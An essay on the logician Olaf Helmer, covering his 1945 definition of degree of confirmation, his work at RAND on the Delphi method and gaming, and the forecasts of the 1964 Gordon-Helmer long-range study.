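# Olaf Helmer (1910–2011): logician, RAND forecaster and co-founder of the Institute for the Future

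## From Berlin to Chicago: Helmer as a logician, 1910–1945

Olaf Helmer (1910–2011) was a German-American logician who became one of the founders of organised forecasting. From 1946 to 1968 he worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, with close ties to the US Air Force. There he helped create the Delphi method of questioning experts about the future. He then co-founded the Institute for the Future. His earlier career in logic and mathematics began in Berlin in the early 1930s and lasted until the last years of the Second World War.

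Helmer learned his philosophy from the logical empiricists, a movement centred in Berlin and Vienna that took logic and empirical science as the model for philosophy. Its members rejected traditional metaphysics and used mathematical logic to approach philosophical questions. Philosophers in Vienna put much of their effort into clearing science of meaningless statements, but Sprenger (2020), in *Hempel and Confirmation Theory*, points out that the Berlin philosophers Hans Reichenbach and Carl Hempel did not equate scientific philosophy with that project. Hempel preferred "explication", which meant replacing a vague notion from everyday scientific talk, such as "this evidence confirms that theory", with a precise definition. Helmer's main contribution to philosophy before RAND was an explication of confirmation.

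Reichenbach (1891–1953) led the Berlin group. He started out in physics and mathematics and became professor of the philosophy of physics in Berlin in 1926, at Einstein's urging. Nicholas Rescher (2006), in *The Berlin School of Logical Empiricism and Its Legacy*, counts three other founders. Kurt Grelling was a logician who earned his living as a schoolteacher, Walter Dubislav taught at Berlin's technical university, and Paul Oppenheim was a chemist and wealthy businessman who paid younger philosophers to work with him. Hempel and Helmer, as Reichenbach's students, make up the second generation. Rescher studied under Hempel, worked with Helmer at RAND and places himself in the third generation, so he is writing partly about his own teacher and colleague. Most of the detail about Helmer's early life comes from Rescher.

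The group did not last long in Berlin. After the Nazis took power in 1933, Reichenbach left for Istanbul and Oppenheim for Brussels, where Hempel joined him the next year. Dubislav went to Prague in 1936 and killed himself a year later. Grelling also found refuge with Oppenheim in Brussels, but he stayed behind when Oppenheim moved to America, and died in Auschwitz in 1942.

### Two doctorates

Helmer studied mathematics and logic at the University of Berlin, where he and Hempel became close friends. His 1934 dissertation axiomatised geometry in a formal language. Euclid had already derived geometry from axioms, but some of his proofs rely on diagrams. In the first proposition of the *Elements*, he draws two circles and uses the point where they cross, although none of his axioms guarantees that they cross. A formal axiomatisation lists the undefined terms, writes every axiom in symbols and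 fixes the rules of inference, so that a reader can check each proof without looking at a diagram or knowing what the symbols mean.

Reichenbach supervised the start of this work but left the country before Helmer finished. Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology who sat on the executive committee of the Berlin group's society, took over, as he did for Hempel. Library catalogues list the dissertation's author as Helmer-Hirschberg, the name on its title page. Rescher (2005), in *Studies in 20th Century Philosophy*, connects the double name with the Nazi practice of making some people show "non-Aryan" ancestry in their surnames.

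Helmer emigrated to Britain later in 1934. Two years later he took a second doctorate, in philosophy, at Bedford College in the University of London, with a dissertation on Russell's paradox. The paradox, which Bertrand Russell discovered in 1901, concerns sets that are not members of themselves. Most sets are like this. The set of all cats, for example, is not a cat. Let R be the set of all such sets, and ask whether R is a member of itself. If it is, it fails the condition for membership and so is not a member. If it is not, it meets the condition and so is one. Because of this contradiction, logicians could no longer assume that every condition picks out a set.

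Helmer's obituary in the Los Angeles Times' *Passings* column describes him as "studying under Bertrand Russell" in London, but Rescher says that the philosopher Susan Stebbing supervised the dissertation and Russell was one of its examiners. Rescher's account is the better one because he knew Helmer well and drew on information from him.

### Chicago, Urbana and New York

In 1937 Helmer moved to the United States to become a research assistant to Rudolf Carnap at the University of Chicago. Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, had arrived a year earlier and used a Rockefeller Foundation grant to hire both Helmer and Hempel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* entry dates Hempel's stay in Chicago to 1937–38, so the two friends from Berlin were colleagues again for about a year. In America both had more to do with Carnap than with Reichenbach. Helmer then taught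 mathematics at the University of Illinois in Urbana (1938–41) and at City College in New York (1941–44).

During these years Helmer also published research in algebra. In a 1940 paper in the *Duke Mathematical Journal*, he studied entire functions, which are functions of a complex variable that have a derivative everywhere, such as polynomials, the sine and the exponential. He proved that any finite collection of them has a greatest common divisor, which can be written as a sum of multiples of the functions in the collection. The same is true of whole numbers. For example, the greatest common divisor of 6 and 10 is 2, and 2 = 2 × 6 − 1 × 10. The result is less obvious for entire functions because one of them can have infinitely many factors. The sine, for example, has a factor for every multiple of π, because it is zero at each of them.

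In 1943, in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, he identified a property of this system that is enough to prove a further theorem, and he called rings with that property "adequate". (A ring is a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply.) In an adequate ring, any non-zero element a can be split into two factors relative to any element b. The first factor shares no non-trivial divisor with b, while every non-trivial divisor of the second shares one with b. Helmer proved that over such a ring, any matrix can be made diagonal, with each diagonal entry dividing the next, by multiplying it on both sides by invertible matrices. Mathematicians already knew this for the integers, where factorisation always ends, and Helmer extended it to rings where factorisation may continue forever.

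He translated scientific books to add to a junior lecturer's pay. Two of them, Alfred Tarski's *Introduction to Logic* (1941) and Hermann Weyl's *Philosophy of Mathematics and Natural Science* (1949), became well known in English. In *H2O*, Rescher (1997) adds a third, Carnap's *Logical Syntax of Language*, for which he says Helmer received no printed credit. The English edition names Amethe Smeaton as translator. Rescher dates it to 1959, but Hempel (1943), in *A Purely Syntactical Definition of Confirmation*, already cited it as a book of 1937, so Helmer would have done the work in or around his London years, before he became Carnap's assistant. Rescher may have had the story from Helmer, and it may refer to a share in the work, but he offers no evidence for it.

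### The 1945 definition of degree of confirmation

Oppenheim had settled in Princeton in 1939 and resumed his work with Hempel, who now taught in New York. He met Helmer through Hempel. Rescher writes in one passage that Helmer joined them in 1942–44 and in another that he did so in early 1944. The second date fits better with Oppenheim's memory that the crucial work took place in the summer of 1944. While still teaching in New York, Helmer spent three days a week at the Oppenheims' house.

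The three men wanted to define degree of confirmation, a number that expresses how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. Logical empiricists disagreed about whether this needed a new theory. Reichenbach thought ordinary probability and statistics were enough. Carnap wanted a new measure based on formal logic. Karl Popper, the Viennese philosopher of science, thought the whole project was a mistake.

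The group first tried counting possibilities, not yet knowing that this followed Carnap's approach. If three balls are each either red or white, there are eight complete descriptions of their colors. If the first two balls turn out to be red, two descriptions remain, one with a red third ball and one with a white one. The hypothesis that the third ball is red holds in one of these two, so its degree of confirmation is 1/2. But it would also be 1/2 if the first two balls had been white.

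Carnap was working on the same problem, and in the late summer of 1944 Hempel went to stay with him in Santa Fe. The friends had agreed that Hempel would wire "Stop working" if Carnap was far ahead of them or found a decisive flaw. The telegram came within days. Carnap had noticed that their measure, which he traced to Ludwig Wittgenstein, made it impossible to learn from experience. *On Inductive Logic*, published the following April, illustrates this with a larger example. After a hundred observations, the measure gives the value 1/2 to the prediction that the next individual will have a property, whether all hundred had it, or fifty, or none.

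They continued anyway, and by Oppenheim's account Helmer supplied the new idea. He borrowed it from the British statistician R. A. Fisher, whose method of maximum likelihood estimates an unknown quantity by choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. Helmer and Oppenheim developed the idea in full in *A Syntactical Definition of Probability and of Degree of Confirmation* (1945). "Syntactical" means that the definition refers only to the form of sentences. All three men developed the theory together, while Helmer wrote the presentation of probability theory and worked out the technical detail.

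The definition starts from a language with a fixed stock of properties. With p properties there are 2^p combinations that an individual can have, and a distribution Δ states what share of all individuals falls under each combination. Every Δ gives the evidence E some probability, p_Δ(E), which is the likelihood of Δ. One picks the distribution with the highest likelihood, Δ_E, and reads off the probability of the hypothesis H under it:

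dc(H, E) = the probability of H, given E, under Δ_E.

Sprenger omits "given E" when he writes the formula. This doesn't affect predictions about individuals the evidence doesn't mention, but the definition needs the phrase in other cases. If E states that ball a is red and ball b is white, the best distribution is half red. The unconditional probability that a is red is then only 1/2, but the degree of confirmation should be 1 because E entails that a is red.

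If someone draws ten balls from a very large urn and seven are red, the probability of that particular sequence of draws is r^7 × (1 − r)^3, where r is the share of red balls in the urn. This comes to about 0.00098 for r = 0.5 and about 0.00048 for r = 0.9, and it reaches its maximum of about 0.0022 at r = 0.7. The best distribution is therefore 70 per cent red, and the hypothesis that the next ball will be red gets a degree of confirmation of 0.7. In simple cases like this one, the method projects the observed frequency, as Reichenbach's rule of induction does. Helmer and Oppenheim acknowledged the debt and described their method as a generalisation of his rule. Rescher places the project in Carnap's school, which did supply its formal apparatus, but its way of learning from observations came from Berlin.

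If three draws produce three red balls, the likelihood is r^3, which is greatest at r = 1, so the prediction that the next ball will be red has degree of confirmation 1. Carnap thought this "hardly acceptable". He directed the objection at "other authors" who use the observed frequency and did not name his friends, but it applies to them. His own formula is (s₁ + w)/(s + k), where s₁ of s observed individuals had the property, k is the number of combinations of properties in the language and w is the number of those that include the property. If red is the only property in the language, then k = 2 and w = 1, so three reds in three draws give 4/5 and seven reds in ten give 2/3.

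The 1945 definition can be defended in two ways. The first is to treat the value 1 as provisional, as Reichenbach treated the observed frequency as a wager that later observations would correct. A white ball on the fourth draw would lower the value to 3/4. This is fair, but it does not help anyone deciding how much to stake on that draw. The second defence is that degree of confirmation was never meant to be a probability, so a value of 1 need not mean certainty. Degree of confirmation does in fact break the multiplication rule of probability. Given seven reds in ten, the hypothesis that the next two balls are both red gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Under the rule, one should get the same figure by multiplying 0.7 for the first ball by the value for the second once the first is added to the evidence. That value is 8/11, because the extra red ball changes the best distribution, and the product is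 about 0.51. Still, a theory of evidence needs to distinguish what the evidence proves from what three draws suggest, and this measure gives both the value 1. Carnap seems to me to have the better argument.

But Carnap's formula has a weakness too, because its values depend on how the language divides up the possibilities. If the language gains a second property, say "heavy", about which there is no evidence, k becomes 4 and w becomes 2, and the value after three reds falls from 4/5 to 5/7. Sprenger notes that the rival definition does not depend on the language in this way. However, it sometimes yields no single answer. If the evidence is only that b is heavy, the best distributions are those in which everything is heavy, and they leave the share of red things open. The degree of confirmation of "a is red" can then be any number from 0 to 1, which is arguably reasonable because the evidence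 has no bearing on the hypothesis.

Both theories face a problem that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous. An emerald is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it until later and it is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. Helmer's method gives degree 1 to the prediction that the next emerald will be green if "green" is among the language's basic properties, but to the prediction that it will be grue if "grue" takes the place of "green". After the date, the second prediction means that the emerald will be blue. The form of the sentences does not determine which language to use. Goodman was already raising objections to both theories by January 1946, when Carnap wrote a memorandum about them.

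Carnap nicknamed the approach H2O, after Hempel, Helmer and Oppenheim. Oppenheim joked about the German idiom that a failed plan has "fallen into the water". Helmer had already fallen into the water himself in the summer of 1944, when he was sailing on Saranac Lake with the Oppenheims and Einstein and their boat hit a reef and capsized.

Accounts differ on how much of the theory was Helmer's own. Oppenheim credited him with its basic idea. Helmer, writing to Rescher decades later, thought that the underlying ideas had come from Oppenheim and that he and Hempel had contributed most to the details. Rescher goes further than either and treats Helmer as the link to the famous 1948 paper in which Hempel and Oppenheim analysed scientific explanation as deduction from general laws. He reasons that maximum likelihood favours theories that make the evidence more probable, and that the limiting case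 is a theory from which the evidence follows with certainty. The logical connection is real, but the historical claim is weaker, because Hempel's "The Function of General Laws in History" had already tied explanation to general laws in 1942, before Helmer had his idea.

Helmer's work with Oppenheim ended when he joined a wartime group of mathematicians under John Williams, who soon took him to RAND. He published nothing more on the technical theory of confirmation, though he later used the concept to justify consulting experts.

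## Expert judgement at RAND, 1946–1963

The wartime group that took Helmer away from Oppenheim was called the Princeton Statistics Research Group, although it worked at Columbia University in New York. Its director, John D. Williams, helped found RAND in 1946. Helmer was among the first employees, and his identity card was number 5.

RAND started as a project at Douglas Aircraft. Frank Collbohm, an engineer there, proposed that the company house a group of civilian researchers to help the Army Air Forces plan future weapons, and the two sides agreed a contract in the spring of 1946. RAND became an independent corporation two years later, with the new US Air Force as its client. *Early RAND* (Digby, 2001) collects the memories of former staff, who recalled that Collbohm would not let the Air Force dictate what RAND studied or concluded, and that he left researchers free to pursue subjects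 he disliked.

Williams headed the Mathematics Division. He greatly admired John von Neumann, a RAND consultant who worked on game theory and logic, and hired people in both fields. Helmer led one of the division's groups. Its members included Norman Dalkey, who had met Helmer in Chicago while studying under Carnap and had then written his doctorate under Reichenbach. Nicholas Rescher joined in 1954, thanks to Helmer's friendship with Hempel. In 1951 Helmer also brought in Albert Wohlstetter, who had studied logic. Wohlstetter soon moved to the Economics Division, where his work on protecting air bases from surprise attack made him one of the most influential American strategists. Rescher thinks that Wohlstetter alone justified hiring logicians.

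Helmer had less to do with RAND's turn to the social sciences. Rescher credits Williams with persuading the corporation to look beyond military hardware. Helmer agreed, writing in 2005 that RAND would never have become the organisation it was without Williams.

### Helmer's question to Arrow

A question from Helmer led the economist Kenneth Arrow to his impossibility theorem, which had a large influence outside RAND. In the late 1940s, RAND analysts were applying game theory, the mathematics of conflict and bargaining, to international relations, with countries as the players. The theory assumes that each player has consistent preferences, and Helmer asked Arrow, then a young visitor to RAND, what it could mean for a nation to have preferences. Arrow replied that economists had already dealt with the problem, and Helmer asked him to write up the answer. When Arrow tried, he found that there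 was no answer. He confirmed this account in an essay on the theorem's origins.

Majority voting can produce an inconsistent group ranking. If a third of citizens rank three policies in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: it must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how individuals rank those two, and not let one person dictate the result. Arrow began this work in response to a question from Helmer.

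### The first Delphi experiment

Helmer then turned to a different problem about groups, how to combine their members' beliefs. The Air Force wanted forecasts of enemy intentions and new weapons, but nobody had a theory from which to calculate them. The alternative was to rely on informed judgement, as doctors do when they make a prognosis. One RAND project tried combining the published forecasts of horse-racing tipsters, which could be checked against results within a day.

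In 1948 Abraham Kaplan, a philosopher who had studied under Reichenbach, began a more ambitious study with A. L. Skogstad and M. A. Girshick of how well people predict social and technological events. Dalkey (1969) reports in *The Delphi Method* that in RAND's early studies people with more background knowledge predicted slightly better, but that this advantage nearly vanished once the researchers combined individual answers into group predictions. Kaplan's study interested Helmer, who discussed it with Williams and Dalkey. Dalkey and Helmer added repeated questioning with controlled feedback, meaning information that the organisers choose to pass to the experts between rounds.

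They tried this out in 1951 on a question about nuclear war. The experts had to choose which American industries to bomb, as a Soviet planner would. In the scenario, war breaks out in July 1953 and the Soviet Union spends the first month dropping atomic bombs on industrial targets. Each bomb has a yield of 20 kilotons, about the same as the one used on Nagasaki. Each expert estimated the smallest number of bombs that would have to hit their targets for an even chance of holding US munitions output over two years to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

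heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists the seven panel members as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. It describes their task as estimating how many bombs would destroy the United States, but the actual question was narrower and easier to reason about. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart, and the organisers interviewed them after the first and the third.

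The experts did not debate one another. Between rounds, Dalkey and Helmer gave the panel data that one expert had asked for, such as output figures for steel mills. They also passed on considerations that one expert had raised and others might have missed, such as how far the power grid could reroute electricity after an attack. They tried not to reveal any expert's conclusions to the others. Later Delphi studies usually showed the panel a statistical summary of its own answers, so the first experiment relied more on shared information and less on group influence than they did.

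The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a ratio of 100 to 1. The final range was 167 to 360, a ratio of just over 2 to 1. Dalkey and Helmer also calculated corrected final estimates, which Dayé (2020) presents alongside the experts' own in *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America*.

This convergence is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the answer was right. The organisers decided which data and considerations to circulate, and they acknowledged that this inevitably led the experts to some extent. Seven people given the same information may make the same mistake, and no war ever tested their figure. Agreement also does not show that the organisers asked the most useful question. A few years later Rescher worked on a RAND study of an all-out Soviet attack. He remembers it concluding that the economy could recover from the physical damage within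 a couple of years, but that about a fifth of the population would die, mostly from fallout. Soviet forces had changed in the meantime, but an estimate based on munitions output would have missed these deaths, the main effect of such a war.

RAND kept the report secret for about ten years. An unrestricted abridgement, *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, came out in 1962, and *Management Science* published it in 1963. The delay helps explain why some accounts date Delphi to the late 1950s, when Helmer and Rescher published its theoretical defence. Even insiders disagree about the date. Dalkey gives 1953, and Rescher dates the original report to November 1951 in one place and November 1952 in another. Dayé, who worked in RAND's archives, puts the first Delphi study in 1951. Rescher calls the method the work of a committee headed by Helmer. Theodore Gordon,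 whom some accounts name as an inventor, became a RAND consultant only in the early 1960s and worked with Helmer on the 1964 study that made Delphi widely known.

### The epistemology of the inexact sciences

Helmer and Rescher worked out their defence of expert judgement in 1954–55, on evenings and weekends at each other's houses, because Helmer was careful not to do theoretical work on company time. RAND issued the resulting paper, "On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences", in 1958, and *Management Science* published it the next year.

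Helmer and Rescher began by arguing that a field can be scientific without being exact. They used the term "inexact sciences" for fields whose reasoning is partly informal and whose generalisations allow exceptions, including economics, history, medicine and much of engineering. They held that a field is scientific if it is objective, meaning that competent people can check each other's findings. A field can meet this standard without deriving its results mathematically.

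They then turned to the laws of such fields. One example is the generalisation that governments mobilise their armies when they expect an attack. If one government fails to do so, a historian can keep the generalisation by showing what was unusual about the case. Perhaps the government feared that mobilising would provoke the attack. The exception then reveals a condition that nobody had written into the law. This describes well how historians and doctors reason, but someone who can always find an excuse never has to admit that a law is false. The defence works only if the newly discovered condition also holds in other cases.

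In their 1948 paper, Helmer's old collaborators Hempel and Oppenheim had argued that prediction has the same logical form as explanation and differs only in whether the event has already happened. Helmer and Rescher disagreed, arguing that the two have different standards. An explanation should leave no reasonable doubt that the event was to be expected, but a prediction is useful if it merely shows that one outcome is more likely than the others. A forecaster can therefore do good work in a field that has no laws strong enough for explanation.

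I think they required too much of an explanation. Smoking can explain why someone developed lung cancer even though most smokers never do, so an explanation does not always show that the event was to be expected. But the conclusion they needed, that people can predict some things they can't explain, doesn't depend on this. Doctors often predict correctly how an illness will develop without knowing why.

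As the last step, Helmer and Rescher proposed using an expert's personal probability, a number for how strongly the expert believes a hypothesis, to estimate the hypothesis's degree of confirmation. Ideally, a forecaster would state all the evidence and calculate the degree of confirmation, as Helmer had tried to make possible in 1945. But the available definitions covered only very simple formal languages, and an experienced economist or physician also draws on a great deal of background knowledge that nobody has put into sentences.

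Helmer and Rescher required an expert to have wide knowledge of the field and a record of successful prediction. They measured reliability by how often the expert had given the highest probability to the alternative that turned out to be true. Accuracy was how well the expert's probabilities matched the results, so about 70 per cent of the hypotheses that an accurate expert rates at 0.7 should come true. The record also had to be better than a layman could achieve, since in a town where it rains one day in twenty, anyone who always predicts a dry day will be right 95 per cent of the time.

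These conditions make the argument persuasive but limit what it can justify. A weather forecaster can build up a record in a few months, but the members of the 1951 panel had no record of predicting how American industry would stand up to atomic bombing, and people who forecast events decades ahead rarely get the chance to acquire one. Helmer and Rescher could answer that a government facing such a question will consult experts anyway, so it may as well do so carefully. Rescher later described Delphi similarly, as something people resort to when they lack a better theory. That is a reasonable case for using the method, but it gives less reason to trust the panel's answer than a record of successful predictions would.

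The paper also explained why the experts should answer separately. Committee members may give way to "specious persuasion", follow the majority, or cling to an opinion because they have stated it in public. Questionnaires reduce these pressures, and the organisers can still circulate the reasons behind the answers.

Rescher writes that Helmer "never returned" to confirmation after he took up forecasting, but Dayé presents degree of confirmation as a "bridge concept" in the theory behind expert forecasting. Dayé's reading fits the 1958 paper better, since an expert's personal probability substitutes there for degree of confirmation. Rescher co-wrote that paper and is unlikely to have forgotten this, so he presumably meant only the technical programme. Judging experts by their record also resembles the 1945 definition, in that both project an observed frequency onto the next case. Both have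 trouble with small samples, because three correct forecasts in a row do not make an expert infallible.

### Operational gaming

Helmer used operational gaming to study conflicts in which each side keeps reacting to the other, for which questionnaires are less suited. In these games, experts play the decision-makers in a simulated conflict or economy to learn how it might unfold. Helmer had worked on military games since his early years at RAND, and he also designed two commercial games, *Summit* and *Square Mice*, which had mild success.

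In 1962 Helmer and T. A. Brown wrote up SAFE (Strategy and Force Evaluation), a game about planning for a strategic air war. Photographs in Dayé's book show a session in January 1963, with Helmer as game director. Umpires watched the players, an analyst threw dice to introduce chance, and afterwards Helmer reviewed the game with Milton Weiner, a leading advocate of war gaming at RAND. Two months later RAND published a study by Helmer and Edward Quade that applied gaming to developing economies.

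Gaming had little connection with the mathematical game theory that had made Williams want logicians. Rescher recalls that this soon became obvious. A game can reveal a move that planners had overlooked, but a single play depends on the particular players and the dice, so it is a poor guide to an outcome's probability.

### Dalkey's experiments on feedback

By the late 1960s Delphi had spread far beyond RAND. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), which RAND's catalogue lists under the name Helmer-Hirschberg, described a version with four questionnaires. Experts whose answers fell outside the middle half of the panel's answers had to defend or reconsider them. Dalkey guessed that organisations had completed, begun or planned well over a hundred Delphi studies. It was still unclear whether feedback made the experts' answers more accurate or only more similar.

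In 1968 Dalkey began testing this with a team that included Helmer. They needed questions that had verifiable answers the participants would not know, so they took facts from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The participants were paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of 11 to 30. A typical group answered 20 questions, saw the median and quartiles of its answers (the middle answer and the two that enclose the middle half), and answered again.

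A group has some advantage over an individual even without feedback. If every guess is too low, the median is still at least as close to the truth as half of them, and when the guesses fall on both sides of the truth, it generally beats more than half. The experiments therefore had to show that feedback improved on a median that was already better than a typical individual's answer.

Accuracy improved modestly between the first and second rounds. The median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. When accuracy changed, it improved about 64 per cent of the time, and chance alone would produce so large an imbalance less than once in a hundred trials. None of the eleven groups had more losses than gains. However, this comparison cannot separate the effect of seeing other people's answers from that of having a second chance to think.

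Dalkey explained much of the gain by dividing each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate. Suppose the true answer is 110, the holdouts average 100 and an equal number of swingers average 300. The group's average is 200. If the swingers move to 200 and the holdouts stay at 100, the new average is 150, which is closer to the truth even though no one has learned a new fact. This did not account for all the improvement. Dalkey also found that, among people equally far from the median, those whose first answers were further from the truth changed them more, apparently because some of them knew more than they had used the first time.

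The evidence that questionnaires worked better than discussion was weaker. In one experiment, ten graduate students worked in two groups of five that alternated between the two methods. Questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and discussion on 7, a difference that was not statistically significant on its own. In another, 23 people first received feedback, which improved the median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4. They then talked in small groups, which made little overall difference, as the median improved on 9 questions and worsened on 8.

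In the first Delphi round, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, so close agreement was a useful sign of accuracy. After feedback, the spread shrank faster than the error, so a panel that agrees closely in the second round is likely to be further from the truth than one that agreed as closely without feedback. The narrow final range of 1951 should carry less weight for the same reason, although that panel received a different kind of feedback.

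Dalkey also asked some participants to explain answers that lay outside the middle half and passed the explanations to the rest of the group, but this made the group no more accurate than a control group that saw only the statistics. It is hard to know how far this applies to real panels. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, later rejected conventional Delphi as scientifically unvalidated, but Dalkey's experiment did not fully test the method. His participants were students guessing at almanac facts, who probably had few reasons worth passing on, while an economist and an electronics engineer may each know something that the other needs.

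## The 1964 forecasting study and Helmer's public views on the future

In 1963 Helmer began to use Delphi on a much larger scale, to forecast fifty years of science, technology and war. He worked with Theodore Gordon, a Douglas Aircraft rocket engineer and RAND consultant. In their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used "forecasting" to mean mapping out possible futures rather than predicting a single one. They reasoned that governments already plan decades ahead when they rebuild cities or order weapons. Since such plans depend on somebody's intuition about the future, they argued, planners might as well collect experts' intuitions systematically.

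### Six panels and four questionnaires

The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. RAND employed 42 of the 82 as staff or consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor, and Helmer's old friend Carl Hempel. More than 60 per cent of the respondents were engineers, physical scientists, mathematicians or logicians. The list of professions has no heading for biologists or doctors, although the Science panel judged forecasts about immunisation, ageing and heredity.

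Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, the Science panel named inventions it considered both urgently needed and achievable within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the replies into 49 items, including the popular use of drugs to control personality. In the second round, each expert divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods according to how likely the event was to happen in each. The organisers then calculated the year by which each expert gave the event an even chance of happening. For personality drugs, the median of these years was 2050 and the quartiles were 1984 and 2050.

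Gordon and Helmer suspected that vague wording had caused some of the disagreement. In the third questionnaire they therefore specified widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, and the median fell to 2000, with quartiles of 1980 and 2033. In the fourth they excluded alcohol and told the panel that most members expected the event by 2000. They also passed on a minority's view that it would take fifty years or more, because research had barely begun and public disapproval would slow it. The final median was 1983, with quartiles of 1980 and 2000.

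The median moved 67 years earlier, even though the only argument the organisers circulated was for a later date. The new wording and turnover in the panel may each explain part of the shift. The panel had 11 respondents in the second round and 23 in the fourth, so at least 12 of the final answers came from people who had not answered the second questionnaire. Only 8 per cent of those who took part in the Science panel answered all four questionnaires.

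Dayé has questioned whether converging answers amount to consensus, and this example gives good reason to doubt it. In a real consensus, the same people come to accept the same answer to the same question. Gordon and Helmer found that the final quartile range was typically five-eighths of the original one, but they warned against making too much of this because they had dropped some less important items with widely divergent answers and could not tell whether those answers would also have converged. They also admitted that feedback put mild, anonymous social pressure on the experts. They called for research to separate the effects of this pressure from those of good arguments, which Dalkey later studied in experiments.

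### Forecasts about machines

The table gives the main forecasts about intelligent machines and links between brains and computers. An upper quartile of "never" means that about a quarter or more of the panel did not expect the event ever to happen.

| Forecast | Panel | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and national planning | Automation | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
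| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | Automation | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends human intelligence | Automation | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
| The same link | Science | 2020 | 1990–never |
| Education by recording information directly on the brain | Science | 2600 | 1997–never |

In the second round, the Automation panel estimated when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and the upper quartile was "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this question with the IQ test in the third round, and the panel's estimates had a median of 1995 and quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the fourth round, they explained that "comprehends" referred only to behaviour, meaning that the machine had to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

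They offered this as an example of how clearer wording can improve agreement. But the new question was also much easier to say yes to, since a machine could do very well on IQ tests without being the most significant intelligence on Earth. The Science panel had also considered the original idea, and its consensus was that such a machine would not exist for decades, if ever. The 1990 date is therefore weak evidence of when the experts expected machines to surpass people in general.

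Even the narrower forecast was far too early, though the panel agreed on it unusually closely. Across the study, the quartile range was on average about as long as the time to the median date. The range for an event 26 years away would therefore normally have run from about 1981 to 2007, but for the IQ machine it ran only from 1984 to 2000. The experts also gave years by which they were 90 per cent confident an event would happen, typically 1.8 times as far away as their even-chance years. If the IQ forecast followed this pattern, the panel was 90 per cent confident of having such a machine by about 2011, when none existed. AI systems have since gone well beyond such tests. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

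Researchers have made less progress in linking the brain to a computer. Experimental implants let some paralysed people operate a computer, but this restores a lost ability rather than extending a healthy person's intelligence. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, notes that Pentagon researchers had recorded information on the brains of mice.

The Automation panel also expected office automation to displace a quarter of the workforce. Gordon and Helmer listed the forecasts by median date, and this one falls between 1974 and 1979. Almost all the panel thought the resulting unemployment would be a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, but the majority thought governments could prevent the worst of it. Of ten remedies, the panel rated new kinds of jobs and retraining highest, and laws to protect service jobs from automation lowest. Computers did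 spread through offices, but US unemployment in 1979 was only about 6 per cent.

### Other hits and misses

Bauman counts artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation among the successes. Oral contraceptives were easy to predict, because the pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960. The Space panel did well on communication satellites, expecting a global system by 1968; one came into operation in 1969. It did badly on human spaceflight, expecting a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984. The Science panel expected controlled fusion power by 1986 and limited control of regional weather by 1990.

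The Population panel's forecast was too low. It expected 5.1 billion people in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100, but the world had about 6 billion in 2000 and reached 8 billion in 2022. The panel had deliberately departed from past trends because it believed birth control would slow growth sooner. Gordon and Helmer found this optimistic and wondered whether the panel would have kept its estimate after another round or two of examining each other's reasons.

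Bauman also wrongly writes that one panelist predicted the control of gravity and its use to lift enemy troops off the ground. The whole Science panel gave dates for controlling gravity, and Gordon and Helmer added the military use. It appeared in their list of possible military uses for civilian forecasts, and they did not present these uses as predictions. Where the experts had forecast only oral contraceptives, Gordon and Helmer suggested in the same list secretly putting them into an enemy's water supply to limit its population, with contraceptive aid to poor countries as a "non-aggressive version".

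In *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977), Helmer defended long-range forecasts that turn out to be inaccurate, arguing that a forecast should help people tell genuine uncertainty from the kind they can avoid. The 1964 study partly meets this reasonable standard. Its huge range for the link between brain and computer rightly showed that nobody knew the date, but its narrow range for the IQ machine made a very uncertain date look settled, which is worse than giving a wide range around the wrong median.

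### The odds of war

The War Prevention panel gave personal probabilities of another major war, the kind of judgement whose use Helmer and Rescher had proposed in 1958. The median was 10 per cent for the next ten years. For the next 25 years, Gordon and Helmer reported a median of 25 per cent in their summary but 20 per cent in their later comments. The two figures may come from different rounds, since the panel's estimates fell between June 1963 and January 1964.

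Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, writes instead that 25 per cent of the experts "described a nuclear war as highly probable". She seems to treat the median probability as a share of the panel. A median of 25 per cent means half the experts put the chance of war at 25 per cent or less, so most thought war unlikely. The question was also about any major war, nuclear or not.

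The panel thought that if war came, it would most likely grow out of a political crisis (45 per cent) or a smaller war already in progress (37 per cent). It put inadvertent war at 11 per cent and a surprise attack without a crisis at 7 per cent. Wohlstetter had made his name at RAND with work on preparing for surprise attack, but the panel worried much more about escalation.

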